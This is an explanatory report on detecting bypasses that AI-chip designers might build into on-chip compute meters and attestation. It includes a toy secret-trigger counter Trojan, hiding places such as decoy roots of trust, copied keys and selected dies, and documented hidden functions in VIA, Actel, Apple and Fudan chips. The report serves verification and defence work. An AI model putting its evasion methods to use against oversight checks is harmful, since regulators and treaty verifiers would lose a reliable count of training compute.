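# Detecting governance bypasses that a chip designer builds into its own AI accelerators

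## Why the chip designer can be the party to check

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic of machine learning. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices), and an accelerator has thousands of small multiply-and-add circuits that work on a matrix in parallel. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of NVIDIA, the American company with the largest market share, and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for its own data centres. Developers of the largest models run many thousands of these chips for months at a time.

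That dependence on specialised hardware has led governments and researchers to look for ways of governing AI through its chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, states can restrict who buys the chips, and computation can be counted. The European Union's AI Act already uses such a count, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. But the developer supplies the count, and when Ansari compared the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, none of them had an independent technical means of confirming it.

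Some proposals would build that means into the accelerator. The chip would count its own operations, or sign statements about what it is running, and an outside verifier (a regulator, a treaty body, another state) would read the results. But if the company under scrutiny also designed the chip, it could leave itself a bypass, a deliberate and undisclosed way around the count or the statement.

### From specification to working chip

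A chip begins as a specification, in which the designer's architects set out what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers then write the design as source code in a hardware description language. This code, called register-transfer level (RTL) code, specifies what the chip's small storage cells, or registers, hold and how their contents change from one clock tick to the next. A simple counter of multiplications needs only a few lines of RTL, which add one to a stored total on each tick if the multiplier has finished a result. Designers rarely write all the code themselves; they license ready-made blocks, such as memory interfaces, from outside suppliers.

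Software from a few specialist vendors, mainly Synopsys and Cadence, converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The few lines for the counter become hundreds of gates in a chip that may hold 80 billion transistors, as NVIDIA's H100 does. Other software then positions every gate and routes the wires through metal layers above the transistors, producing the layout, a geometric drawing of the whole chip. Some designers do this work in-house, and others share it with a contractor. Google, for example, has long worked with Broadcom on its TPUs.

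The designer sends the layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. For leading accelerators, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. It has masks made from the layout, shines light through them to print the chip's layers one by one onto a silicon wafer, and cuts the wafer into dies, the bare chips. The foundry or a packaging firm then joins each die to its memory. Firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and manages it from inside, comes last. The designer writes it and signs it with a cryptographic key, and the chip rejects firmware without a valid signature. Unlike the circuits of a finished die, firmware can change after the sale.

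Many companies help make a chip, but most of them work from the designer's files. A foundry prints the shapes in the layout and has no particular reason to ask what they are for.

### Metering and attestation

A meter is logic that counts the computation a chip performs. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes about 137 billion operations (2 × 4,096³), and a working meter would add that figure to a running total. A verifier who collected the totals from every chip in a data centre could work out how large a training run had been. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, ten thousand chips reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. If the meters missed half of the operations, the developer could train for another 29 days and still report a total no higher than the threshold.

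No governance meter of this kind exists yet. Ansari puts on-chip metering in the category "requires R&D", the second lowest of four, which covers ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the feature, and that it would take four more years before enough chips in use had it.

The proposals he reviews follow three architectures:

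- Small security blocks spread across the chip. Each holds a usage allowance that runs down as the chip computes, and each blocks essential logic until it receives a valid licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a per cent of an H100's transistors. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks, but they lie exposed across the surface of the chip with no single protective boundary around them.
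- One separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which watches all instructions and data going to and from the accelerator. It is easier to harden physically. It is also a single point of failure, and nobody has published what passing all of the chip's traffic through it would cost in speed.
- The performance counters that accelerators already have. The H100 counts FLOPs, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other chips, so this route is the cheapest. Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined adversary, because firmware can reach the counters and their makers meant them for debugging.

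He suggests adapted counters for domestic regulation of cooperative cloud companies, and guarantee processors where more is at stake. An attacker would exploit the physical weaknesses in this list after getting hold of an honestly designed chip, by probing exposed blocks or opening an enclosure. A designer who wanted an inaccurate meter could build one without attacking the chip. The estimate of development time also assumes that the leading chip firms, which are the designers, will build the meter.

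Unlike a meter, which measures a quantity, attestation produces a signed statement from the chip about its identity and the code it is running. A small part of the chip, called the root of trust, holds the secret key used for signing. In a simple version, the verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip computes a digest of its firmware (a short fingerprint that changes if the firmware changes at all), signs the digest together with the random number, and returns the digest and signature. The verifier checks the signature and compares the digest with the one expected from approved firmware. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

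NVIDIA already offers a commercial service of this type, Fleet Intelligence, which monitors data-centre GPUs for their owners. As NVIDIA describes the integrity check, a software agent on the customer's server collects measurements from the GPU, which signs them using certificates that lead back to NVIDIA's root of trust. The agent sends the signed measurements to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

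This arrangement makes sense for a customer who fears that an intruder has altered a GPU's firmware, since NVIDIA knows better than anyone what the firmware should look like. It would be much less useful to a verifier who suspected NVIDIA, because NVIDIA supplies the certificates, the reference values and the service that compares them. A chip with a bypass in its original design would hold a genuine key and match the reference values. Attestation is also limited more generally because a firmware digest covers software, so two chips with different circuits could return the same digest.

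### When designer, operator and developer are one firm

Most governance proposals seem to assume three separate companies, with NVIDIA designing the accelerator, a cloud company owning and running it, and an AI laboratory renting it to train a model. A regulator who wants to meter the laboratory's computing has some reason to rely on NVIDIA. NVIDIA has an interest in selling chips, but helping one customer cheat would require the two companies to conspire and would put NVIDIA's whole business at risk for a small gain.

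Google's TPUs remove that separation. Google designs the chip, runs it in its own data centres and trains its Gemini models on it. If a regulator required a meter on the TPU, Google's engineers and contractors would write the RTL for the counter. Google would also sign the firmware that reads the counter, install the keys used for the chip's attestations and have physical custody of the machines. The counter's total would limit what Google itself could train.

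The usual protections are much less effective when the chip's designer is also its owner. Firmware signing keeps out anyone who lacks the key, but Google has the key. A tamper-proof enclosure makes it harder for an owner to change the circuit after manufacture, which doesn't help if Google put the bypass in the original design. Comparing a chip with its reference values detects departures from what the designer intended, so it would miss a bypass that the designer intended. These measures would still stop a rogue technician or an outside intruder, but they do not prevent Google from building in a bypass.

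Google is the clearest case but not the only one. Amazon designs its Trainium accelerators, runs them in its own data centres and develops its own models, and Huawei combines the same roles in China with its Ascend chips. Even NVIDIA is more than a supplier, since it operates hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service and trains a family of models called Nemotron. Google also rents TPUs to outside developers, including Anthropic. For those training runs, the designer and the developer are separate companies, but the designer is still the operator.

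International agreements extend the problem to chip designers that don't have the same shareholders as the laboratory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets the standard that verification should work even against states determined to hide a violation. Such a state could instruct or persuade a chip designer on its territory to build in a bypass, whoever owned the designer. A Chinese inspector would therefore have as much reason to doubt an NVIDIA chip in an American laboratory as an American inspector would have to doubt a Huawei Ascend chip in a Chinese one.

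Chip designers such as Google have the position and opportunity to cheat, but that is no evidence that any of them would. TPUs do not yet have a governance meter to bypass. A company that built a bypass would run a serious commercial and legal risk, and some of its engineers would know. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their six layers of verification for this sort of reason, but they call the programmes' effectiveness unclear because it depends on the number of accomplices and their continued loyalty. In chip design the number could be small, because a counter takes a few lines of code and an exception to it might take no more.

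### Whom hardware-security research distrusts

Researchers have studied malicious circuits, known as hardware Trojans, for about two decades. In most of that work, the suspect is either the foundry or an outside supplier. The foundry might add something to the chips it makes from the designer's clean layout, a worry that grew as Western companies and armed forces came to depend on factories abroad. The supplier might sell the designer a ready-made circuit block with a hidden function. In both cases the designer is the victim and does the checking. It has a golden reference, a design or chip known to be free of Trojans, to compare with the suspect one.

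If the designer is the suspect, the verifier starts with none of this. The files are the designer's trade secrets, and the verifier sees them only if the designer hands them over. A chip can match its layout in every detail and still contain the bypass, because the bypass may be in the layout too. Comparing chips from the same production line will not help either, because all of them would carry the same circuit. Methods from the older research can still be useful, but each has to be re-examined for steps where it implicitly relies on trusting the designer.

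Baker and colleagues are among the few writers on chip governance who consider this difficulty. They say that on-chip features offer the fullest view of what an accelerator is doing and may eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But they also see "severe security challenges", such as untrusted suppliers. Two of the open research problems they list follow directly from that example. One is to determine whether a scanned image of a chip's layout matches its source code in a hardware description language. The other is to develop thoroughly vetted, open-source circuits for the security functions and then get them into leading AI chips, a step only the chips' designers can take. Solving the first would make it possible to check the silicon against code that an outsider can read, and solving the second would mean that the code for the most sensitive parts no longer came from the designer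 alone.

They also describe ways to rely less on the chip, such as mutually vetted devices that tap the network cables between accelerators or record the accelerators' power use. Some versions could be added to existing hardware. They think states will probably be able to circumvent both the on-chip and the off-chip layers until there is substantial progress on the open problems.

Official schemes for tracking chips have so far had a narrower aim, to stop smuggling, and they rely on the designer. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can show the US Commerce Department which chips they have and where. The tool now covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Chip Security Act, a bill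 before the US Congress, would make some form of tracking compulsory for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had yet to release or pass the final text. An earlier version, which Huizenga (2026) offered to the House in June in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would accept on-site audits, which need nothing from the designer. It would also accept location checks that run on the chip's own software or firmware, and periodic attestations in the everyday sense of a company's word that all of its chips are accounted for. It does not direct the government to require location features that need physical changes to the hardware, and it does not cover chips inside the United States.

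## What counts as a designed-in bypass and what ruling one out requires

Accelerators contain debugging modes, spare instruction codes and ordinary design mistakes, any of which might let some computation go uncounted by a governance meter. Not all of these gaps are bypasses, so a verifier has to know which would amount to cheating and what it would take to show that a chip has no bypasses. Because no governance meter exists yet, the test case has to be hypothetical.

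### A toy meter

Suppose an accelerator has a matrix unit that multiplies two 16 × 16 blocks of numbers in a single step, called a matrix operation. Each matrix operation consists of 8,192 additions and multiplications (2 × 16³). A counter sits beside the matrix unit. The designer and the verifier have agreed on a rule that the counter must advance by one with every matrix operation and that nothing may set it back. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices would advance the counter by 16,777,216. The verifier could multiply that figure by 8,192 to get the job's total of about 137 billion additions and multiplications. A real meter would be more complicated, partly because a training run spreads over many chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a worked example of FLOP counting for that case.

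Now suppose the designer has added a small circuit that compares incoming data with a secret 64-bit pattern. When the pattern arrives, the counter stops but the matrix unit keeps running. The next time it arrives, the counter starts again. Anyone who doesn't know the pattern will see a working meter, because there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible patterns and random tests have almost no chance of producing the right one.

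Researchers call the condition that activates such a circuit the trigger and the resulting harm the payload. In the toy example, the trigger is the pattern and the payload is the stopped counter. *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (Waksman, 2014) divides triggers into those that depend on data and those that depend on time. A data trigger can be a single value, like the toy pattern, or a sequence of events. A time trigger can be as simple as a 40-bit counter, which would set off the payload after about 18 minutes on a chip running at one gigahertz. Random tests of a design typically stop after a few million clock ticks, which is a few milliseconds at that speed.

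Waksman calls a backdoor stealthy if its payload has less than a 1-in-*n* chance of activating in any one clock tick of testing, where *n* is usually large, such as 2³² or 2⁶⁴. In his account, a backdoor has to stay dormant during testing to be useful, because the company's own testers would otherwise find it. But if the company is the suspect, its testers may find the bypass and keep quiet, so a verifier can't assume that every bypass has an obscure trigger, or any trigger at all.

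The payload is also easier to hide in a meter than in most circuits. Waksman considers it difficult to tamper with a program's instructions or data, because the program may crash and alert its user. Stopping the toy counter doesn't affect a program's calculations, and the user may well want the count to be wrong.

### A definition

Thomas and Francillon point out in *Backdoors* that researchers and journalists use the word "backdoor" without a rigorous definition. For hardware, Waksman defines a backdoor as an alteration to a chip's circuits that provides a way of intentionally violating the instruction set architecture, the agreement on what software can expect from the chip. This definition works well if the designer is honest and somebody else has altered the design, but if the designer is the suspect, there may never have been an unaltered design. The designer also writes the instruction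 set architecture, which need not mention a meter. A verifier therefore has to judge the chip against the metering rule that both sides agreed on.

Waksman deliberately excludes dishonest designers. He assumes that companies don't sabotage their own products, and if a whole company is malicious, he thinks there is little to do but "wait for that company to go bankrupt or get sued". This is reasonable for a chip that harms its buyers, but an accelerator with a bypass would serve its buyers well, so they would have no reason to sue or buy elsewhere.

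For governance purposes, then, a designed-in bypass is a feature of the chip as the designer supplies it, including its settings, its keys and any firmware the designer signs later, that meets three conditions:

1. Someone who knows about it can use the chip while the meter records less than the agreed rule requires, or while the attestation misreports the chip's identity or code.
2. The designer created it for that purpose, or discovered it and kept it for that purpose.
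3. The designer has not disclosed it to the verifier.

Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposes a similar test for software, firmware and hardware. A mechanism counts as a backdoor only if it satisfies all three parts of the test, "intent", "consent" and "access". In a case like Google's TPU, the relevant consent would have to be the verifier's, because the chip's owner may have consented to the bypass.

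The definition separates a bypass from four other things that could let computation go uncounted:

| What it is | Who causes it | Deliberate? | Disclosed to the verifier? | In the designer's own files? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed-in bypass | Designer | Yes | No | Usually |
| Accidental bug | Designer | No | Not until someone finds it | Yes |
| Documented debug or test mode | Designer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
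| Foundry's Trojan | Foundry | Yes | No | No |
| Later tampering | Operator | Yes | No | No |

The entry for a bypass is "usually" because a designer could keep a set of files without the bypass to show visitors. A Trojan added by a foundry also counts as a designed-in bypass if the designer asked for it.

Tampering can be harder to separate from a designed-in bypass when the same company designs and operates the chips, but the two involve quite different work. An operator has to tamper with each chip after it arrives, and Baker and colleagues suggest that physical monitoring, for example with tamper-evident cameras, could counter that. A designer can put the bypass in every chip without extra work on each one, before any camera is running.

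### Hard cases

A factory test mode gives the manufacturer unusual access to a chip's internal state so it can look for defects before the chip ships. The manufacturer normally closes this access afterwards, often by blowing a fuse, a bit of memory on the chip that can change only once. Suppose the designer's documents describe the test mode and list it as closed, but it is open on the delivered chips, and software in test mode can overwrite the toy counter.

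The verifier knew that the mode existed but not that it still worked. This is a bypass if the designer left the mode open in order to use it, and a bug if somebody at the factory skipped a step. In either case, the designer has to disclose how each delivered chip is set as well as describe the design. This is a practical problem. Baker and colleagues note that hardware often has an option to switch off secure boot, the check that a chip starts only with approved firmware and operating software.

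An arithmetic unit that the specification does not require the chip to count is a different sort of problem. Accelerators usually have general-purpose arithmetic circuits as well as matrix units. A developer could run part of its training on those circuits without advancing the toy counter, which would still be following the agreed rule. If the verifier knew about the circuits when it agreed to count only matrix operations, it accepted a weak rule, but the designer hid nothing. If the designer left the circuits out of the documents, or claimed that they were much slower than they are, the chip has a bypass.

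Petrie (2025), who proposes the small security blocks that could be spread across a chip, describes much the same risk in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. He calls it "execution bypass", in which an attacker rearranges the computation to use only paths that no security block controls. His remedy is to audit the physical layout and check that several blocks control each path for computation or data. For a meter, the equivalent would be a list of every circuit on the chip that can do arithmetic, with its speed, and a decision about each one. The speeds would need checking too, since Baker and colleagues warn that an untrusted designer might publish false performance figures.

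Another example is a counter that undercounts operations in one number format. Developers train neural networks on numbers stored in 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and a matrix unit can often do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the toy matrix unit handles two pairs of 8-bit blocks in one step but the counter advances only once, the counter misses half the operations. Ten thousand such chips, each doing 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would complete 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 29 days but report only 10²⁵.

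If the designer had explained this convention, the verifier could double the 8-bit total. Without that explanation, the first and last conditions of the definition would hold and the purpose would be unclear. The undercount has no secret trigger, since every 8-bit job causes it. A verifier could find it by running one job of known size in each format, but would have to think to test every format.

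The worst case is a flaw that could pass as a mistake. Suppose the toy counter misses an operation whenever some other event happens in the same clock tick. Honest engineers make such timing errors, and the circuit would look the same whether the flaw was accidental or deliberate. *Backdoors* introduces the idea of deniability for this problem, as part of working out who is responsible for a backdoor.

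Evidence of intent would have to come from outside the circuit. It might come from emails, design review minutes or an engineer's testimony. It might also come from the company's own software, for instance if its training programs caused the coincidence a thousand times as often as anyone else's. A verifier who found only the circuit could say that the count was wrong, but not that the designer had made it wrong deliberately.

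### Whether intent matters to a verifier

Intent makes no difference to the accuracy of the count. A developer can use an accidental flaw just as well as a deliberate one, and may learn of it long before the verifier does. Accidental flaws are common enough to worry about. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey of methods for checking chip designs, warns that weaknesses introduced before manufacture can remain undetected into deployment. Most checking still depends on labour-intensive simulation and analysis.

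A verifier should therefore look beyond the definition for any undisclosed way around the meter, regardless of who put it there or why. This is easier in one way, because nobody has to determine what an engineer intended.

Intent still affects how to search. Manufacturing defects occur roughly at random, so a reasonable number of tests has a reasonable chance of finding one. A designer chooses where to put a bypass and what triggers it, knowing which tests the chip will undergo, so a search that is good at finding mistakes may be nearly useless against a careful designer.

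It also affects what happens after a discovery. An honest company will want to correct a mistake, whereas evidence of a deliberate bypass would cast doubt on every other document the company had supplied. For ambiguous cases, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier could first ask for clarification or investigate narrowly, and later demand more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the computing cluster or a partial penalty. An agreement could also require the designer to repair or withdraw any chip that undercounts, whatever the designer's motives.

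### Where a bypass can sit

Each stage in the making of a chip offers somewhere to put a bypass, and an inspector would see something different at each:

- The specification. An inspector might notice an instruction code marked "reserved", an operation missing from the list of those to count, or an exemption that is wider than it needs to be. Waksman mentions reserved bits as a way for a designer to provide for a backdoor at this early stage.
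- The RTL. The toy bypass would appear as a comparison with a fixed 64-bit number and an extra condition on the line that advances the counter. It would be plain to anyone who read that line and understood it. Waksman assumes that a backdoor needs at most some tens of bits of storage and a few gates. He also assumes that code audits will miss some backdoors, since they already miss some innocent mistakes.
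- The netlist and the layout. An engineer can alter either one after the software has generated it. An inspector with the RTL might find gates in the netlist that no line of code accounts for, or shapes in the layout that match no gate. Some changes are subtler. Waksman describes backdoors that depend on analogue effects, or on physical properties such as temperature and voltage, and that a digital simulation of the design would not reveal.
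- Firmware and fuses. An inspector could compare the firmware with its source code and read out the fuse settings, but might have to rely on the chip for the reading. Baker and colleagues point out that firmware takes part in attesting to itself, so malicious firmware could hide its own malicious properties. They suggest that an inspector may have to take some chips apart and scan the memory that holds the earliest start-up code.
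- Keys and random numbers. If the designer has kept a copy of a chip's secret key, it can sign any statement it likes on another computer, and the chip itself will show no trace. A random number generator can be almost as opaque. Numbers from a predictable but well-scrambled sequence look random to an observer who doesn't know how the designer produced them. Petrie concedes that the integrity of these generators can be difficult to verify, and proposes some security blocks that do without them.
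- Only some of the dies. The designer could order two versions of the chip, or set the fuses differently on part of a batch, and offer the honest chips for inspection. An inspector who examined one of those would see nothing wrong, because nothing would be wrong with it.

Baker and colleagues also note that a designer might use a well-vetted, open-source root of trust as a decoy, leaving it unconnected to the functions it is supposed to control. An inspector who looked only at that block would find no flaws. The toy counter could be a decoy in the same way if its circuits were faultless but received a signal from only half of the matrix units. To detect a decoy, the inspector has to trace the wires from the block into the rest of the chip.

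### The verifier's argument in five premises

To conclude that the toy meter can be trusted on every chip in a data centre, a verifier needs all of the following to be true:

1. The disclosed design is complete. The designer has handed over everything that determines how the chip behaves, including the source code of blocks licensed from other companies. This covers omissions from the specification and missing parts at every later stage. It would be false if the pattern-matching circuit sat inside a licensed memory interface that the verifier received as a sealed file.
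2. The disclosed design contains no bypass. This covers the specification, the RTL, the netlist and the layout, as far as the verifier has them. It would be false if the pattern-matching circuit were there in the RTL and the reviewers had overlooked it.
3. The silicon is that design. This covers any difference between the layout that the verifier examined and the circuits that the foundry made, so it would also deal with a foundry's own Trojan. It would be false if the designer had sent the foundry a second layout.
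4. Every deployed chip is like those examined. This covers a bypass on selected dies. It would be false if the designer had kept the altered chips for its own data centre and given the inspectors chips from another batch.
5. Firmware, fuses and keys cannot reopen a route. This covers a firmware update that halts the counter, a fuse that restores the test mode, a copied key and a predictable random number generator.

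The literature already contains most of this argument in pieces. When the designer is untrusted, Baker and colleagues require both that the hardware match its claimed design and that the claimed design be free of backdoors. To address a backdoor added during design or manufacture, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a statistical sample of the finished chips. The audit would support the premise that the design contains no bypass. The imaging would support the premise that the silicon matches the design and, if the sample is fair, that all the chips are similar. But the auditors would still depend on somebody to give them the complete design.

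Petrie does more to protect keys from the designer. His security blocks use public-key cryptography, in which one key creates a signature and a different key checks it. The chip holds only the checking key, fixed permanently in its circuits, and the outside authority keeps the signing key, so the designer has no secret to copy. This suits an off-switch, which has to check that a licence is genuine, but not a meter, which needs a secret key to sign its own reports.

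For chips that do hold secrets, Baker and colleagues propose letting the verifier revoke keys, including the one the designer normally uses to sign firmware updates. The two sides would also create the reference values for firmware together, by simulating an honest start-up on a system that protects the designer's code. Baker and colleagues say the difficulties may be resolvable. None of these measures is yet routinely used to govern AI chips.

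The premise about firmware, fuses and keys must stay true for as long as the chips run, and that may be the hardest part to ensure. Under Waksman's "Principle of Last Action", a hardware device is secure only if trusted engineers are the last people to deal with it before its release. He reasons that hardware doesn't change after release. But firmware does, so the designer always has the last action unless the verifier controls the updates.

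The conclusion depends on all five premises, so doubts about them add up. A verifier who was 90 per cent confident of each, and could treat them as independent, would be only 59 per cent confident of the conclusion (0.9⁵). At 99 per cent for each, confidence in the conclusion would be about 95 per cent. Running several checks on one premise reduces the doubt about it. If two independent methods would each find a hidden circuit 90 per cent of the time, both would miss it only 1 per cent of the time. However, a second method for checking the silicon does not help a verifier whose set of files is incomplete.

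### Why the claim is hard to prove

To rule out a bypass, the verifier has to show that no route around the meter exists. A single working pattern would refute that claim, but establishing it means excluding every pattern, sequence of events and setting on all the chips. A thousand failed searches might mean that the meter has no bypass or that the searchers looked in the wrong places.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists an "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the challenges of checking AI agreements. It calls the party that wants to show its compliance the Prover. An honest Prover may have no simple way to show that it didn't build a bypass.

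A negative claim about a chip can still sometimes be proved. A chip has a fixed set of gates, and for a small enough circuit a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. The verifier can also narrow the claim. Even for an accelerator with 80 billion transistors, it only needs to rule out hidden functions that affect the count. It could ignore a secret instruction that only made the chip run hotter.

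The parts that matter are the meter, the root of trust, and every connection through which the rest of the chip could influence them. Baker and colleagues make a similar concession when they speak of verifying the hardware "or at least the hardware security module", a part of the chip set aside for security functions. A claim limited to such parts is useful only if the verifier can show where the boundary lies and that nothing crosses it undetected. Whether the verifier can show this depends heavily on how the designer arranged the chip.

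### What limits the designer

The designer also faces constraints. The first is scale, because a bypass that works on only a handful of chips is of no use for training a large model. At the rate assumed earlier, a single accelerator would need around 790 years to reach the AI Act's threshold, and a hundred would need nearly eight years. Petrie's main security goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and Baker and colleagues consider thousands of chips running for several months. A verifier therefore doesn't have to find every altered chip, and a random sample has a fair chance of including one if altered chips make up a large share of the total.

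A useful bypass also has to work for weeks. The toy counter would have to stay stopped, or stop repeatedly, while the matrix units ran at full speed. Ten thousand H100s at their rated 700 watts draw seven megawatts, so a counter showing idle chips would be hard to reconcile with the electricity bill. A designer could reduce the discrepancy by hiding only part of the work, but it would gain less from the bypass.

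The operator also needs to be able to set off the payload from software, because opening 10,000 servers to probe each chip is impractical. The trigger must therefore begin with something that a program or firmware update can supply, which helps an inspector decide where to look. The secret pattern, or an instruction that generates it, must also be present in the software of a working data centre, where other people might find it.

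Time triggers and permanent undercounts are exceptions because they need no command. But they affect every chip that carries them, including any that the verifier takes away to test. A counter designed to stop after 30 days would also stop in the verifier's laboratory if the test ran for that long.

Finally, some of the staff have to know about the bypass, though perhaps only a few. Each small part of a chip has few authors, and Waksman thinks attackers are more likely to be a small number of compromised people than whole teams. One engineer could write the extra line for the toy counter. A handful of others might have to explain it away in reviews, and somebody in the data centre would have to know how to use it. They would have to hide it from many colleagues. Waksman cites one chip from STMicroelectronics, a European manufacturer, that needed more than 200 engineers in eight units, and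 he notes that thousands may have access to a piece of hardware during its creation. Companies also often employ more people to check a design than to write it.

How many people must take part depends a good deal on where the bypass is hidden. A second layout for selected dies would involve the engineers who prepare layouts, the staff who deal with the foundry, whoever keeps the two kinds of chip apart in the warehouse, and probably some people at the foundry. Copying a signing key might involve only the one or two people present when the company created it, and would leave nothing in the silicon for an inspector to find.

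## Hidden functions found in shipped chips

There are no governance meters to examine yet, but researchers have found undisclosed functions in other kinds of chips, sometimes after the chips had been on the market for many years. The four cases below are fairly well documented in public. None involves an AI accelerator or a function that interferes with a count. But each function let people who knew about it bypass a protection that the chip's users relied on, so the cases offer some evidence of how a governance bypass might be discovered and how much its discoverers could prove.

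| Chip | Typical use | On the market from | Function made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIA C3 (Nehemiah version) | Cash machines, shop tills, small office computers | 2003 | 2018 |
| Actel ProASIC3 | Military and industrial equipment | 2005 | 2012 |
| Apple A12 to A16 | iPhones | 2018 | 2023 |
| Fudan FM11RF08S | Contactless cards, such as hotel keys | 2020 | 2024 |

### What the functions allowed

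The ProASIC3 is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip into which the buyer loads their own circuit. That circuit can be a valuable secret, and Actel, the American company that designed the chip, told customers that nobody could read it back out. In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) reported that hidden functions in the chip's test port, locked with a 128-bit key, gave access to the customer's circuit and to areas of memory that should have been inaccessible. They found the same weakness in three related product lines. An owner can't remove it with an update because it is in the silicon.

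*God Mode Unlocked* (Domas, 2018) described a second, smaller core embedded alongside the main one in the VIA C3, a processor that runs ordinary PC software. According to a description of his project, *hardware backdoors in x86 CPUs*, commands to this second core bypass all memory protections and privilege checks. Switching it on should require control of the operating system, but on some machines it was on by default, so any program could alter the kernel, the central part of the operating system.

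Apple's chips contain hardware registers that let software write to the iPhone kernel's memory despite a hardware protection meant to prevent it. iTnews' *"Forgotten" debugging registers enabled Triangulation exploit against iPhones* reports that the feature is in five generations of chips, from the A12 to the A16. An analyst on Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, explains that most of these registers fall outside every address range in Apple's device tree, a firmware file that lists where software can find the hardware.

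Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics sells unlicensed chips compatible with MIFARE Classic, a contactless card developed by the chipmaker NXP. In 2020 it released the FM11RF08S, which it advertised as a more secure version and which withstood every known attack that needs only the card. Teuwen (2024), in *MIFARE Classic*, found that the chip also had a hidden key. Anyone who knows this key and has the card for a few minutes can work out all the keys its owner has set and copy the card. Teuwen's employer, Quarkslab, summarised the work in *MIFARE Classic static encrypted nonce and backdoors* (2024), which reports that the same hidden key opens every FM11RF08S and that the cards have been found in hotels across the United States, Europe and India.

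Fudan's previous chip, the FM11RF08, had a similar function with a different key. The chip was on the market by November 2007, so the function went unreported for more than 16 years. Teuwen also found that the older key worked on cards that NXP had made between 1998 and 2001 and on an old card from the German company Infineon. The function did less harm than it might have, because MIFARE Classic was already badly broken and researchers had been advising people to replace it.

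### How they came to light

As far as the published accounts show, nobody found any of these functions in an audit before the chip went on sale. The ProASIC3 case comes closest to a planned audit, but outsiders carried it out seven years after the launch. Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs, a London company, wanted a demanding target for a new way of analysing chips. According to their conference slides, their criteria were high security specifications, military use, and samples and development tools available without restrictions.

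They learned some of the test port's commands from files that Actel's design software produces. They then tried other commands and used changes in the chip's power consumption to help tell different operations apart. The scan took two weeks. Extracting the key took 32 hours with their equipment, and they estimated that it would have taken 2,000 years with standard laboratory instruments. Quo Vadis Labs owned a patent on the technique and was seeking funding to develop it, which is a reason for some caution about that comparison. The evidence that a locked test facility existed is stronger, because Microsemi, which had bought Actel by then, did not deny it.

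Teuwen was studying the FM11RF08S's new defences, not looking for a backdoor, when he tried some light fuzzing, which means sending a device unexpected inputs and watching what happens. The card responded to a command he hadn't expected it to have. He calls his approach "more instinctive than formal", and the timing was partly chance. He had owned samples since 2020 but hadn't examined them seriously, and other enthusiasts began to do so only around 2022.

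Teuwen was also lucky that the hidden key relied on the same weak cipher as the card's ordinary keys, because he could recover it with an attack he had just devised against those keys. If the designer had used a modern cipher, Teuwen might have been left with an unexplained command and no way to find out what it did.

Domas found the C3's second core by following a trail through six public patents. The work was slow ("Following patents is painful", one slide reads), but his success is encouraging for a verifier. Companies describe their inventions in patents and put commands into their software tools, and it is hard to keep all of that consistent with a secret. However, Domas and the ProASIC3 researchers had documents that happened to mention the right part of the chip, and a designer hiding a bypass could make sure that nobody wrote about it.

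In the Apple case, attackers used the hidden function before researchers found it. *Operation Triangulation attacks relied on an undocumented hardware feature* (Paganini, 2023) reports that Kaspersky discovered a spying campaign against iPhones while monitoring its own corporate Wi-Fi network. The attack began with an iMessage that the victim didn't have to open. Kaspersky's analysts took the attack apart and learned which registers it used. If the attackers had left Kaspersky's staff alone, the function might still be secret. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, dates the attackers' activity to 2019 or earlier, although this doesn't establish that they knew about the registers for that long.

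The Apple registers would also have been difficult to find by reading software. Kaspersky's analysts found that Apple's firmware didn't use them, so a reviewer could have read every line of it without learning that they existed. The hardware source code would presumably have shown them, if the reviewer had all of it and knew how to interpret a register that no program needed.

Each of the four functions would have falsified the first premise of the verifier's argument, that the designer has disclosed everything that determines how the chip behaves. Apart from the Apple attackers, whose methods nobody has explained, the people who found these functions had no special access, only finished chips, public documents and as much time as they wanted.

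### Backdoor or test feature

None of the discoverers established why the functions were there, although Skorobogatov and Woods thought they had. They reported that names associated with the hidden function appeared in Actel's free design software, and that the function was part of the chip's overall security scheme. They concluded that it must have been a deliberate backdoor.

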